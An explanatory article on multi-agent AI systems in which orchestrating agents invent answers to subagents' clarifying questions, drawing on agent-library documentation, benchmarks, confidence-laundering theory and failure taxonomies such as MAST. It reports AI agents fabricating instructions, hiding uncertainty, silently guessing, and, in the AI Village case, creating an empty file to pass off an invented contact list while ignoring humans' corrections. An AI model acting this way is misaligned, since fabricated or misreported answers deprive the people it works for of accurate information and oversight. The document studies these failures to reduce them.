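# When an orchestrating AI agent invents answers to its subagents' clarifying questions

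## What happens when an orchestrator answers a question it cannot resolve

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a database. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes its task. A multi-agent system divides one task among several agents. Commonly, a person (the human principal) makes a request, one agent (the orchestrator) splits it into parts, and other agents (the subagents) carry out the parts and report back. The principal's wishes determine what the task means.

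When a request leaves out details, a subagent may find more than one reasonable way to read its part of the task. It can then send the orchestrator a clarifying question, asking for the information it needs to choose between them. If the orchestrator lacks that information too, it can say so or ask the human. The failure is to do neither and give a confabulated answer, which is a confident instruction unsupported by any information the orchestrator has. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive, since a language model can produce a fluent instruction whether or not it has grounds for one.

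### Why the subagent sees only a brief

A subagent often has to ask about things the human has already said, because it never saw that conversation. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, a parent agent passes an ordinary subagent only the prompt it writes for it. (A "fork", which branches off from the current conversation, is the exception.) Anthropic presents this isolation as a benefit because a research subagent can read dozens of files and send back only its final message, which keeps the text of those files out of the main conversation.

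Other developers make the same choice. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, a manual page for an agent product, warns that subagents cannot see the earlier conversation. They get a goal and some background written by the parent, plus any standing instruction files in the project folder, and they have no tool for asking the user questions. The manual's example of a bad brief is "Fix the error", which doesn't tell the subagent which error to fix. Nikolay_Kolev complained about such briefs in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor. The reply quoted Cursor's own instructions to the parent agent, which require it to write a detailed task description because the subagent cannot see the user's message.

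Research systems vary more in what they show a subagent. In *Hermes* (2026), a system that splits up reasoning problems, a subagent never sees the original problem. *AOrchestra* (2026) copies the original question into the subagent's prompt for reference. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker the overall goal and the results of any tasks its own task depends on, but the orchestrator chooses the wording of that goal. A subagent that sees the human's request doesn't need to ask questions the request answers, but it may still need to ask about details the human left out.

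### The failure in four steps

Vstorm's *Subagents for Pydantic AI* is a library for adding subagents to an application. Its documentation page *Parent-Child Questions* describes a data-analysis subagent sending a question to its "parent", the orchestrator.

The subagent notices that its data include revenue but don't specify a period. Because it is instructed not to guess, it calls the `ask_parent` tool with the question "Should I analyze Q1, Q2, or full year revenue?", and its task enters a waiting state. The orchestrator replies through the `answer_subagent` tool with the text "Analyze full year revenue". The subagent then resumes, treats the reply as an instruction, and analyzes the full year.

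The library can run this exchange in two modes. In synchronous mode, the question interrupts the orchestrator, which must answer before the subagent can continue. In asynchronous mode, the orchestrator carries on with other work and finds the question when it next checks on the task. In both modes, the answering tool takes a task identifier and the answer text, but has no field for the answer's source.

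The programmer can also cap the number of questions a subagent may ask, which prevents endless loops. The analyst in the example may ask three. Vstorm suggests one or two for simple tasks and five to ten for exploratory work. Once a subagent reaches the cap, it should proceed on its best judgment or return partial results. An invented answer also uses up one of the subagent's few chances to get a real one.

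### The same reply, with and without support

Whether the orchestrator made a mistake in the revenue example depends on the human's request, which the documentation page does not show. If the human asked, "How does our annual revenue compare with the plan?", the orchestrator's reply passes on what the human said and is sound. If the human wrote, "Have someone go through the revenue figures," the same reply is invented unless some other record settles the period. Without such a record, "Analyze Q1 revenue" would have been equally unsupported. The subagent receives the same message in both cases.

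The outcome does not distinguish the cases either, because the human may have wanted the full year all along. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how often unsupported choices turn out right. It tested seven agents on a simulated phone, with tasks that left out details about a fictional user, some of which only that user could supply. One agent, Kimi K3, asked for 15.9% of the details that only the user could supply, yet it met 39.3% of the grading criteria that depended on them. The two figures average over tasks differently, so the gap is not an exact measure of lucky guesses, but asking is unlikely to account for all the correct values. Where possible, the benchmark used hidden values that differed from the apps' default settings, to make lucky guesses rarer. A correct result is therefore weak evidence that an answer had support.

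A companion page, Vstorm's *Questions Example*, does include the human's request, but the request doesn't support the orchestrator's answer. The human asks, "Analyze our sales data." According to a comment in the code, the analyst subagent may ask which quarter to analyse, and the orchestrator would then answer "Q4 2024". The request names no quarter, and the orchestrator can't look one up because its only tools are for managing subagents. In another example on the page, the human wants a plan for a mobile app, and the planning subagent asks whether the app is for iOS, Android or both. The orchestrator tells the human that it will answer "Both platforms" instead of asking, even though the human is the only person who could settle the question.

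A programmer wrote these illustrations. They are not recorded runs and don't show how often real orchestrators behave this way, but they do show how easily the failure can be mistaken for normal operation. Neither page on questions mentions consulting the human.

### Three kinds of clarifying question

What the orchestrator ought to do depends on where the answer is. Sample questions from Vstorm's documentation illustrate the possibilities.

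- **Answerable from the conversation.** A subagent finds three sales files, for 2023, for 2024 and for all years, and asks which to use. If the human named a year, the orchestrator has the answer already.
- **Answerable by looking something up.** A subagent finds one column of gross revenue and one of net revenue and asks which belongs in the margin calculation. The company's reporting guide may settle it.
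- **Principal-only.** A subagent asks which platforms a new app should run on, and the human has recorded no decision anywhere the agents can reach. Only the human can settle it.

A question's kind depends on where its answer can be found, not on its wording. The orchestrator can answer the revenue question from the conversation if the human wrote "annual", or by lookup if a project file defines the reporting period. If neither is true, only the principal can answer it.

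Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, make a similar distinction for single agents between unstated preferences, which only the user can clarify, and facts that an agent should check with its tools. In one of their examples, a user asks to move to a "later" flight. The agent makes the wrong booking if it looks up the available flights but never asks what "later" means. Asking for a ticket number, however, wastes the user's time, because the airline's system holds it.

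Across 19,022 decision steps from simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, they also found that 89.1% of the cases needed no information from the user. That figure includes cases the earlier conversation could resolve, so it covers both kinds of question that an orchestrator can answer without the human. The proportion can't be assumed to hold for subagents' questions, because customer-service simulations come with databases that hold most of what an agent needs, whereas a subagent with its own tools may already have tried the obvious lookups before it asks. Still, the count makes it plausible that a good share of an agent's uncertainties never need to reach a person.

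Past behaviour can blur the line between details an orchestrator can infer and those it can't. Ning and colleagues treat a detail as inferable when the user's history shows a dominant pattern. Past reservations can identify "my usual restaurant", for example, but not tomorrow's party size. By that standard, if the human has ordered twelve revenue reports, all for the full year, the orchestrator has good reason to answer "full year". But the history only supports a default, and habits change. In some of the benchmark's tasks, the user's recent choices depart from the older pattern. The safest reply would give the pattern as its reason.

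An orchestrator may also have to search before it can tell whether a question is principal-only. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a missing requirement that can be resolved either by searching existing records or by asking a human. An agent may keep searching after it submits a question, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds first. The search never succeeds for a principal-only question, so a failed search is a reason to ask the human. An orchestrator that makes up an answer ignores that reason.

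### What the orchestrator can reply

Six responses are open to an orchestrator. The table gives each one as it might look in the revenue example.

| Response | In the revenue example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a source | "Full year: the human asked for annual revenue." | The conversation, or a record already read, contains the answer |
| Look it up | The orchestrator reads the project file, then answers and cites it | A reachable record contains the answer |
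| Escalate | The orchestrator asks the human and relays the reply | Principal-only questions |
| Reply "unknown" | "The request gives no period and I found none on file." | Principal-only questions, when no human answer is available yet |
| Give a flagged assumption | "No one has chosen a period. Assume the full year and say so in the report." | Principal-only questions, when a provisional result is better than a delay |
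| Confabulate | "Analyze full year revenue." | Nowhere |

The last row also covers questions that a lookup would have settled. An orchestrator that invents a time period when it could have opened the project file has confabulated just as much as one with no file to open.

Escalation means passing a question up the chain until it reaches someone who can answer it, which for a principal-only question is the human. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money on a person's behalf, requires every request for review to go to the human, and a parent agent cannot approve its subagent's request. Applied to clarifying questions, that rule would prevent the orchestrator from confabulating answers, but it would also send the human every question the orchestrator could have answered from the conversation. Escalation need not halt all work. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent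 with a pending question continues with the steps that do not depend on the answer.

If the orchestrator replies "unknown", the subagent has to choose, and it might analyse all three periods or return partial results. The orchestrator can also choose a period itself and label the choice as a guess. When a subagent gets no reply, Vstorm supplies wording for its report, which should state that it received no answer, that it defaulted to the full year 2024, and that someone can rerun the analysis for another period. The figures are the same as if the orchestrator had replied "Analyze full year revenue", but the human reading the report learns that nobody chose the period. A subagent that receives an invented answer has no reason to add this note, so in this example inventing an answer does more harm than never replying.

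Models differ in how readily they label guesses. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that GPT and Claude models, except the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google's models more often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. The models were responding to a simulated user, and they may behave differently when the message comes from another agent.

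### Two failures that look similar

A subagent can guess instead of asking, which leaves the orchestrator with no question to answer. This is common in single agents. Claude Opus 5, the best performer in the tests by Ning and colleagues, asked for only 44.2% of the details that it could not have inferred. In the revenue example, the subagent did ask, and the orchestrator was at fault. Training subagents to ask more often would reduce silent guessing, but it would not help with principal-only questions if the orchestrator made up the replies.

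An orchestrator can also misstate an answer it has. If the human asked for Q2 and the orchestrator replies "full year", anyone who compares the reply with the conversation can find the error. The same comparison won't expose an invented answer, because nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

Long conversations produce a case in between. Many agent systems replace old messages with a summary when the model's context fills up, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can silently drop a constraint the user stated early on. Suppose the user said "Q2" and the summary left it out. If the orchestrator then answers "full year", it is confabulating because it no longer has the user's words, even though a full log would expose the mistake. If it can reach that log, it should look up the answer there.

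### When the orchestrator should answer

An orchestrator can still be right to answer without asking the human. Much of its value comes from sparing the human questions, and agents do ask needless ones. Ning and colleagues found that between 23% and 40% of agents' individual requests for information obtained no new detail that only the user could supply. When the researchers added an explicit clarification phase, agents obtained more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

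Some decisions also belong to the orchestrator. If a subagent asks whether to return its results as a table or as plain text, and only the orchestrator will read them, the orchestrator can answer based on its own needs. The human can delegate further decisions in advance. If the human had written "pick whatever period you think is most informative", the orchestrator could legitimately have answered "Analyze full year revenue", because the human had authorized it to choose.

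## Theory: how an invented answer hides doubt from the rest of the system

When an orchestrator answers a question, it passes on a conclusion and leaves out most of what led to it. People in organisations do the same, and March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, called this uncertainty absorption. The receiver gets the conclusion in place of the evidence and so can't judge how firm it is. Suppose a sales manager reads forty letters from customers and tells the head of production that customers want a cheaper model. The head of production can't tell whether thirty-eight of the letters agreed or only twenty-one.

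Organisations need people who can read the source material and pass on only their conclusions. There is little point in employing a sales manager if the head of production has to read the letters too. Agent systems depend on this for the same reason when a subagent returns only its final message. The drawback is that the receiver has to rely on the sender.

If the human asked for annual figures, an orchestrator that replies "Analyze full year revenue" absorbs uncertainty in this ordinary way, because it is summarising words it could quote. Uncertainty absorption explains why the subagent can't tell this reply from a confabulated one. But the concept describes people summarising what they know, and an orchestrator that confabulates an answer has no such information to summarise.

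Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues reviewed the book's influence on management research and found that scholars of different schools still draw on it, although it grew out of the industry of the 1950s. Applying the idea to software is a bigger step. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should borrow from organisation science, but also that a system of language-model agents differs fundamentally from a human organisation, partly in its incentives. An employee's incentives come from a contract, the visibility of the work and the balance of risk and reward, whereas an agent's come from a specified reward function. A sales manager who makes up a customer survey may lose the job, but an orchestrator that makes up a reporting period faces no similar consequence unless its developers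 penalised such answers in training.

### How a guess becomes a settled premise

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a closely related argument about agents. It defines "confidence laundering" as what happens when one component makes a shaky decision and hands over only the result, and the next component relies on that result more than it should. The term applies equally to answers to clarifying questions, search queries, retrieved passages and plans.

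Their argument starts with premature commitment. A component may be weighing several options, but it has to pick one before the doubt is resolved because the next component needs something definite to work on. A search engine, for example, needs a single query, even if the component writing it is undecided among three. This point fits an orchestrator's reply less well, because Vstorm's answering tool allows early commitment but doesn't force it. The tool accepts any text, so an orchestrator could write "The request gives no period" as easily as "Analyze full year revenue".

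The uncertain decision handoff comes next. The component passes its choice to another component that will act on it. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary communication because the receiver takes over responsibility for the next step. In one of their invented examples, a user asks in which country the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent's summary says only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Whoever works from the summary doesn't learn that there was a choice to make.

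The laundering happens when the receiver treats the choice as a settled premise. Shi and colleagues attribute this largely to form. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks as though someone has checked it. In the revenue example, the subagent gets a short, grammatical instruction from the agent that assigned its work. It calculates annual totals, picks a chart to suit them and writes a summary about the year. All three depend on an assumption about the period that isn't stated in any of them.

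The loss of doubt has a simple mathematical form. Let π be a probability distribution over the possible outputs, and let Φ be the rule that turns it into a single output, y* = Φ(π). Shi and colleagues compare two agents choosing among three search queries:

- The first gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.
- The second gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

If Φ returns the most likely query, both agents send the same one. Φ is therefore many-to-one, so nobody can recover the distribution from the query.

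Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is about 0.34 bits for the confident agent and 1.58 bits for the undecided one, almost the maximum for three options. Once the agent sends a single query, the entropy of what the receiver sees is zero in both cases. Shi and colleagues use this drop in entropy as a rough measure of what the handoff removed, but don't claim that it captures every kind of loss.

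A receiver can't tell whether the agent was in doubt by estimating risk from the output alone. If its estimate g depends only on y*, then g(y*) is the same for the confident agent and the undecided one. A receiver with other evidence can do better. For instance, a subagent that receives an implausible sales figure can check it against the data. But with a principal-only question, the subagent has nothing to check against and can judge the reply only by its wording.

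The theory also has a gap concerning confabulation. Shi and colleagues worry about doubt that the sender has but that is lost in transmission, whereas an orchestrator may have no such doubt. Suppose its training data contain many more annual revenue reports than quarterly ones, and it would answer "full year" twenty times out of twenty. Its distribution would then be concentrated on that answer, and passing the distribution along would mislead the subagent further, because it would receive a made-up period with a high confidence score. In that case, the subagent needs provenance, a record of whether the period came from the human, a file or the model.

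### What the paper tested

*Confidence Laundering* is mainly an argument, but it includes some small experiments. In the most informative one, Shi and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one source. They withheld the supporting passages, so Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, had to write a web search query, read the results and answer. They ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers scattered across many groups, they labelled the model uncertain on that question.

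They then tested how well a predictor could recover that label from different kinds of handoff. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
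| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The accuracy column needs more careful reading than AUROC, which isn't inflated when one group is much larger than the other. In a breakdown of 600 questions elsewhere in the paper, 77% to 82% are in the uncertain group, depending on difficulty. If the accuracy figures use the same labels, a predictor that always said "uncertain" would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than the first two rows of the table and about the same as the third.

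Shi and colleagues want agents to pass on data from their internal states. That option scored best, but it had an advantage because the data came from the same model whose behaviour defined the labels. It also requires access to a model's internals, which they concede may rule it out for closed systems. The third row matters more for an orchestrator's replies. A description in plain words closed about two thirds of the gap between the worst and best handoffs, and any orchestrator can write one. It also did much better than a bare score, perhaps because a score doesn't show what the doubt is about. A subagent told only that an answer is 60% certain has no basis for choosing between searching the files again and leaving the choice to the human.

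A further experiment compared the overconfidence of several models with and without an uncertainty signal from upstream. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model, but the paper doesn't explain how it measured overconfidence, so the result is weak evidence.

These tests give some evidence that a bare answer loses information about doubt. But none of them involved a subagent asking an orchestrator a question, or a human who could have settled the matter. This paper offers an argument, but no direct evidence, that subagents build on invented answers as the theory predicts.

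### When it is worth asking the human

Shi and colleagues don't say how much doubt would justify interrupting somebody. Elementary decision theory gives a rule for that. Let p be the probability that the orchestrator's best guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking the human. Guessing costs (1 − p)L on average, and asking costs c, assuming the human replies and knows the answer. The orchestrator should therefore escalate when

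(1 − p)L > c.

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system. In the revenue example, say the guess has an even chance of being right (p = 0.5), a report on the wrong period wastes 60 minutes, and answering a question takes 5 minutes of the human's time. Guessing wastes an expected 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes, six times as long as asking takes. Under the rule, guessing is better only when p exceeds 1 − c/L, which here is 1 − 5/60, or about 0.92.

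The threshold depends heavily on how long a wrong choice would take to fix. If it took 6 minutes, as it might for the colour of a chart, a guess with a better than 17% chance of being right would take less time on average than a 5-minute question. Asking delays the work more if everything has to stop until the human gets back from lunch, and less if the subagent can clean the data in the meantime.

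The weak point is p, because the orchestrator has to estimate it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the known weaknesses of language models. Suppose the true p is 0.5 but the orchestrator estimates it at 0.95. It calculates an expected loss of 3 minutes, decides that a 5-minute question isn't worth asking, and guesses. The real expected loss is 30 minutes. The orchestrator applied a sound rule correctly but used a wrong estimate. Whether such a rule helps in practice has to be tested, and "Tests of ways to prevent invented answers" covers an experiment on clarification by value of information.

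### What a label is worth

The rule so far treats every wrong guess as a full loss, but the human may notice the error in time, and is more likely to notice if the report points to it.

Suppose that review catches 70% of wrong assumptions when the report flags them and 20% when it doesn't, and that a caught error loses no time. With p and L as before, a flagged assumption has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 × 60 = 9 minutes. Without the flag, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 24 minutes. The guess is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the flag alone saves an expected 15 minutes.

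Even when an error is caught, somebody has to redo the work. If that takes 15 minutes, the expected losses rise to 14.25 and 25.5 minutes. The label then reduces the expected loss by 11.25 minutes, which is less than before but still well worth one extra sentence.

Asking is still the best option in this example, at 5 minutes, but labeling a guess lowers the threshold for guessing. In the simpler case, where caught errors add no time, a flagged guess beats a question once p exceeds about 0.72, compared with about 0.90 for an unflagged guess. An orchestrator that labels its guesses can therefore ask the human less often without doing more damage.

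The 70% catch rate holds only if people read the flags. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The same could happen with a report that flags forty assumptions, most of them trivial. If the catch rate for flagged errors fell to 20%, the label would be useless. It makes more sense to flag only the choices where an error would do serious harm.

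### Several guesses in one task

A long task may raise many questions, and a series of individually sensible guesses can produce a report that probably contains a mistake. To use illustrative numbers again, if an orchestrator makes five independent guesses, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 0.9 each the figure is 59%, and at 0.95 it is 77%.

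Independence is a strong assumption. An orchestrator may decide early on that the report is for investors and choose the period, the currency and the level of detail to match. Those guesses tend to be right or wrong together. If five guesses, each with a 0.8 chance of being right, depended entirely on one such belief, they would all be right 80% of the time and all wrong 20% of the time. The average would still be one error per task, the same as for independent guesses.

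Later steps may not correct an invented answer. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. An orchestrator's replies to subagents also come early, because the subagents base their work on them.

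Labeling invented answers as assumptions and listing them also helps the human reader, who can check the list instead of searching the whole report for details the orchestrator made up.

### Compared with the subagent's own guess

An invented answer can be better than letting the subagent guess, because the orchestrator often has more context. For example, its context may show that the human is preparing for the annual general meeting, which makes "full year" more likely but doesn't settle the reporting period. An orchestrator can also keep the parts of a task consistent. If one subagent analyses revenue and another analyses costs, and each picks its own period, the report may subtract fourth-quarter costs from annual revenue. Having the orchestrator guess one period for both avoids this error, but it also removes the mismatch that might have alerted someone to the ambiguity.

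Suppose the subagent would guess correctly with probability 0.5 and flag the guess. Using the review figures above, the expected loss is 9 minutes. An unflagged answer from the orchestrator does better only if (1 − p) × 0.8 × 60 is below 9, where p is the orchestrator's chance of being right. The orchestrator would therefore need enough extra context to raise p above about 0.81.

Much of this depends on the subagent flagging its guess. If the subagent would have guessed silently, both guesses have the same 20% catch rate, and the better-informed agent should choose. Ning and colleagues' phone benchmark showed that silent guessing is common, so an orchestrator that invents an answer may be no worse than the realistic alternative. The best of the three options is for the orchestrator to use its extra context and label its answer as a guess. With p = 0.6 and a flag, the expected loss falls to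 7.2 minutes.

An invented answer is worse than a silent guess in one way, because it makes the question look settled. The trace shows a subagent asking about the period and the orchestrator replying. A reviewer who wonders where "full year" came from will find that exchange and may well stop looking. If the subagent had guessed, the reviewer would find no explanation, which would at least be a reason to ask.

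Reid and colleagues describe a case in which AI agents came to treat an invention as fact in this way. AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, each with its own computer, and share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. These agents were peers, and no orchestrator was answering a subagent's question, so the case shows only how a fabrication can gain credibility as it passes through a shared record. Reid and colleagues suggest that a note of who created the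 file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real contact list.

The other argument against the invented answer is that subagents tend to trust messages from above. According to Reid and colleagues, agents that receive a delegated request tend to assume that someone has authorized it, and developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. This raises the concern of a security problem known as the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has permission, and the second agent complies because the request looks legitimate. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, since a message from upstream doesn't prove that the principal approved it.

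Their argument is about permissions, and they treat the tendency as a risk factor without giving a rate for it. Applying the argument to clarifying questions takes an extra step. The orchestrator has the authority to tell a subagent which period to analyse, so the subagent isn't wrong to comply, but it is wrong to take the instruction as evidence of what the human wants. A subagent that had made its own guess would have no such evidence and might keep looking for clues, whereas one that has been given an instruction has little reason to keep looking.

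A stricter message format doesn't remove this problem. Another of Reid and colleagues' examples helps to show why. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose using a form with fixed fields instead. If the departure airport and cabin class are blank, the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to get them from the contractor.

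The remedy works if the chatbot asks the contractor. If it instead enters "Melbourne" because most of the staff live there, the booking still goes ahead, because the format check passes whether the contractor named the city or the chatbot made it up. An extra field for the source of each entry would let the booking agent tell the difference. But the chatbot could invent the source too, so the field would be more reliable if ordinary software filled it in from the conversation log.

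## Failure taxonomies built from recorded runs

If orchestrators invent answers in practice, their traces (the records of messages and actions in each run) should contain examples. Several research groups have read traces in bulk and sorted the failures into a failure taxonomy, a list of named kinds of failure. A taxonomy can indicate how common a failure is if it has a label for that failure.

### How researchers built MAST

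*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. The figures below come from the October 2025 version, and earlier versions differ. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines, from five systems that write software, solve maths problems or operate everyday apps. They started without a list of expected failures, described what went wrong in their own words, and continued until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. The revised list has 14 kinds, which the paper calls failure modes.

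Next came a test of whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. In each of three rounds, three experts independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

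The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems, too many for people to read, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of them. With the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt, o1 agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which was about 74% here (calculated from the other two figures). Chance agreement was high because most runs lack most kinds of failure, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will often agree by luck. o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were also marked by the experts.

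Those averages may not hold for every label. The team released only 21 expert-labelled traces, too few to contain many examples of a rare failure. A MAST count also clearly depends on which model assigns the labels. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) asked other models to assign MAST labels and scored them by F1, which combines the share of failures found with the share of reports that are correct. With an ordinary prompt, open models from four developers scored between 0.14 and 0.38, whereas o1 had scored 0.80 in the original study. The two set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough.

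### What the percentages measure

Four of the 14 modes resemble the failure in which an orchestrator invents an answer. The definitions in the table are shortened from the paper's appendix.

| MAST label | Definition | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and doesn't request more | 6.8% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that could affect another agent's decisions and doesn't share it | 0.85% |
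| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards another agent's input or gives it too little weight | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions don't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |

The 6.8% figure for failing to ask must be a share of all recorded failures rather than of runs, because the 14 percentages add up to 100 even though a single run can contain several failures. A breakdown of 400 runs with open models supports this reading. Those runs alone contain 327 cases of needless step repetition, which is listed at 15.7%, but 15.7% of all 1,642 runs would be only 258.

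The rates are also dated, since the runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, all from early 2025 or before. Even among these models, the rates differed widely. In the breakdown of open models, 31 of 200 runs with CodeLlama contained a failure to ask, compared with 5 of 200 with Qwen. A single rate for "multi-agent systems" averages over differences of that size and is not a reliable estimate for current models.

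Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of two software-writing systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT. Withholding appeared only in failed runs, and they conclude that it is probably a critical fault. Failing to ask was slightly more common in successful runs (10% against 5% for ChatDev, 8.3% against 5.6% for MetaGPT), which would fit the idea that unsupported choices often turn out right. But the percentages match groups of 10 to 20 runs, so each probably represents a single run, and neither pattern is strong evidence.

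### Fitting an invented answer to the labels

In the revenue example, the subagent asks which period to analyse and the orchestrator replies "Analyze full year revenue" without any basis.

"Fail to ask for clarification" could describe the orchestrator, which didn't know the period and didn't ask the human. It doesn't describe the subagent, which did ask. The definition allows this reading because it doesn't specify who should have asked whom. But MAST covers failures inside autonomous runs, where there is normally no human to ask. The label also wouldn't distinguish an orchestrator that misled a waiting subagent from a lone agent that guessed.

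"Information withholding" requires an agent to have information, and the orchestrator has none about the period. An annotator could argue that it withheld the important fact that nobody had chosen a period, but that argument works only if the orchestrator had noticed this. "Ignored other agent's input" would fit an orchestrator that never replied, but this one did.

"Reasoning-action mismatch" fits only when the orchestrator's recorded reasoning conflicts with its message, for example when it notes in its reasoning that the request gives no period, then states one as fact in its message. Anyone with the full record can see the conflict. One of the published examples is similar. In HyperAgent, a system for fixing software bugs, an agent worked out the cause of a bug and a possible repair in its reasoning, but sent the planning agent only some code excerpts, without the repair. Annotators could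 spot the difference because HyperAgent logs each agent's reasoning separately from its messages. This is the second most common mode in MAST, but the 13.2% figure covers every kind of mismatch, and no breakdown isolates invented answers.

### The phone agent and the supervisor

One of the paper's example traces, in which a username format goes unmentioned, involves a phone agent and a supervisor. This matches the team's multi-agent version of AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated email, music, shopping and other apps. In that version, the supervisor receives the task and holds the user's personal details, including passwords. Each app has its own agent, which can read the app's documentation and is instructed to ask the supervisor for clarification when necessary.

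In the trace, the phone agent doesn't tell the supervisor what format the username must have, and the supervisor doesn't ask. The logins fail repeatedly, and the task fails. Cemri and colleagues label this excerpt as information withholding, which covers the phone agent's failure to speak up but not the supervisor's failure to ask. Here the subagent has the missing information, whereas in the revenue example the subagent needs it.

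Now suppose neither agent knows the format. The phone agent asks the supervisor, which replies "Use the email address" without checking anything. Withholding no longer applies, because neither agent has the format to share. The phone agent didn't stay silent, and the supervisor didn't ignore it. An annotator might still pick "fail to ask for clarification", reasoning that the supervisor should have found out before replying. Another might pick "incorrect verification", the MAST label for failing to check crucial information during a run. Both labels are defensible, but neither records that one agent asked a question and another made up the answer.

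The altered case would be easy to notice, because a wrong username format causes a login error and somebody reading the trace would look for the reason. But when the reporting period is wrong, the subagent calculates annual totals without an error, the report looks complete, and the reader has no reason to check the exchange where the period came from.

### Requests that got a bad reply

Two other published excerpts contain a real request for missing information followed by a poor response. They show how annotators classify such exchanges when no label fits, though neither is a clear case of an invented answer.

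In the first, a user wants five stars on every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asks the supervisor for an access token, a credential that the app issues after login. The supervisor looks for it among the stored account passwords, and the run goes wrong because an agent uses the password as the token. The annotators labeled this "fail to ask for clarification", although the excerpt opens with an agent asking. Perhaps they meant that someone should have asked a further question about what the token was. Either way, they applied a label for missing questions to a wrong answer, so the 6.8% may include other bad answers.

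The second comes from a pair of agents working on a maths problem about ribbon for gift bows. The problem omits the amount of ribbon and the size of the bows. The agent doing the work reports that it can't solve the problem without this information and gives examples of the figures it would need. The agent directing the conversation tells it to keep solving. When the first agent explains again that it needs more information, the directing agent repeats its message word for word. The label here is "unaware of termination conditions", which means failing to recognise when to stop.

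The directing agent gave no figures in its reply, so it did not invent anything. If it had made up a ribbon length and a bow size, the other agent could have calculated an answer and finished. The run would then have avoided the endless loop it was labeled for, but the result would have been worse.

### Taxonomies from 2026

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy covers the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling. Three people checked a random 200 of the failed debates, and the automatic labels matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 of 0.84 for the detailed labels.

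Two of the labels seem relevant to clarifying questions. "Interpretation mismatch between agents" applies to 98 of the 3,211 failed debates (3.1%), and "poor information sharing" to 29 (0.9%). These low rates are weak evidence about orchestrators, because the debating agents all received the question directly. Subagents that see only a brief have far more opportunity to misread what the human wanted.

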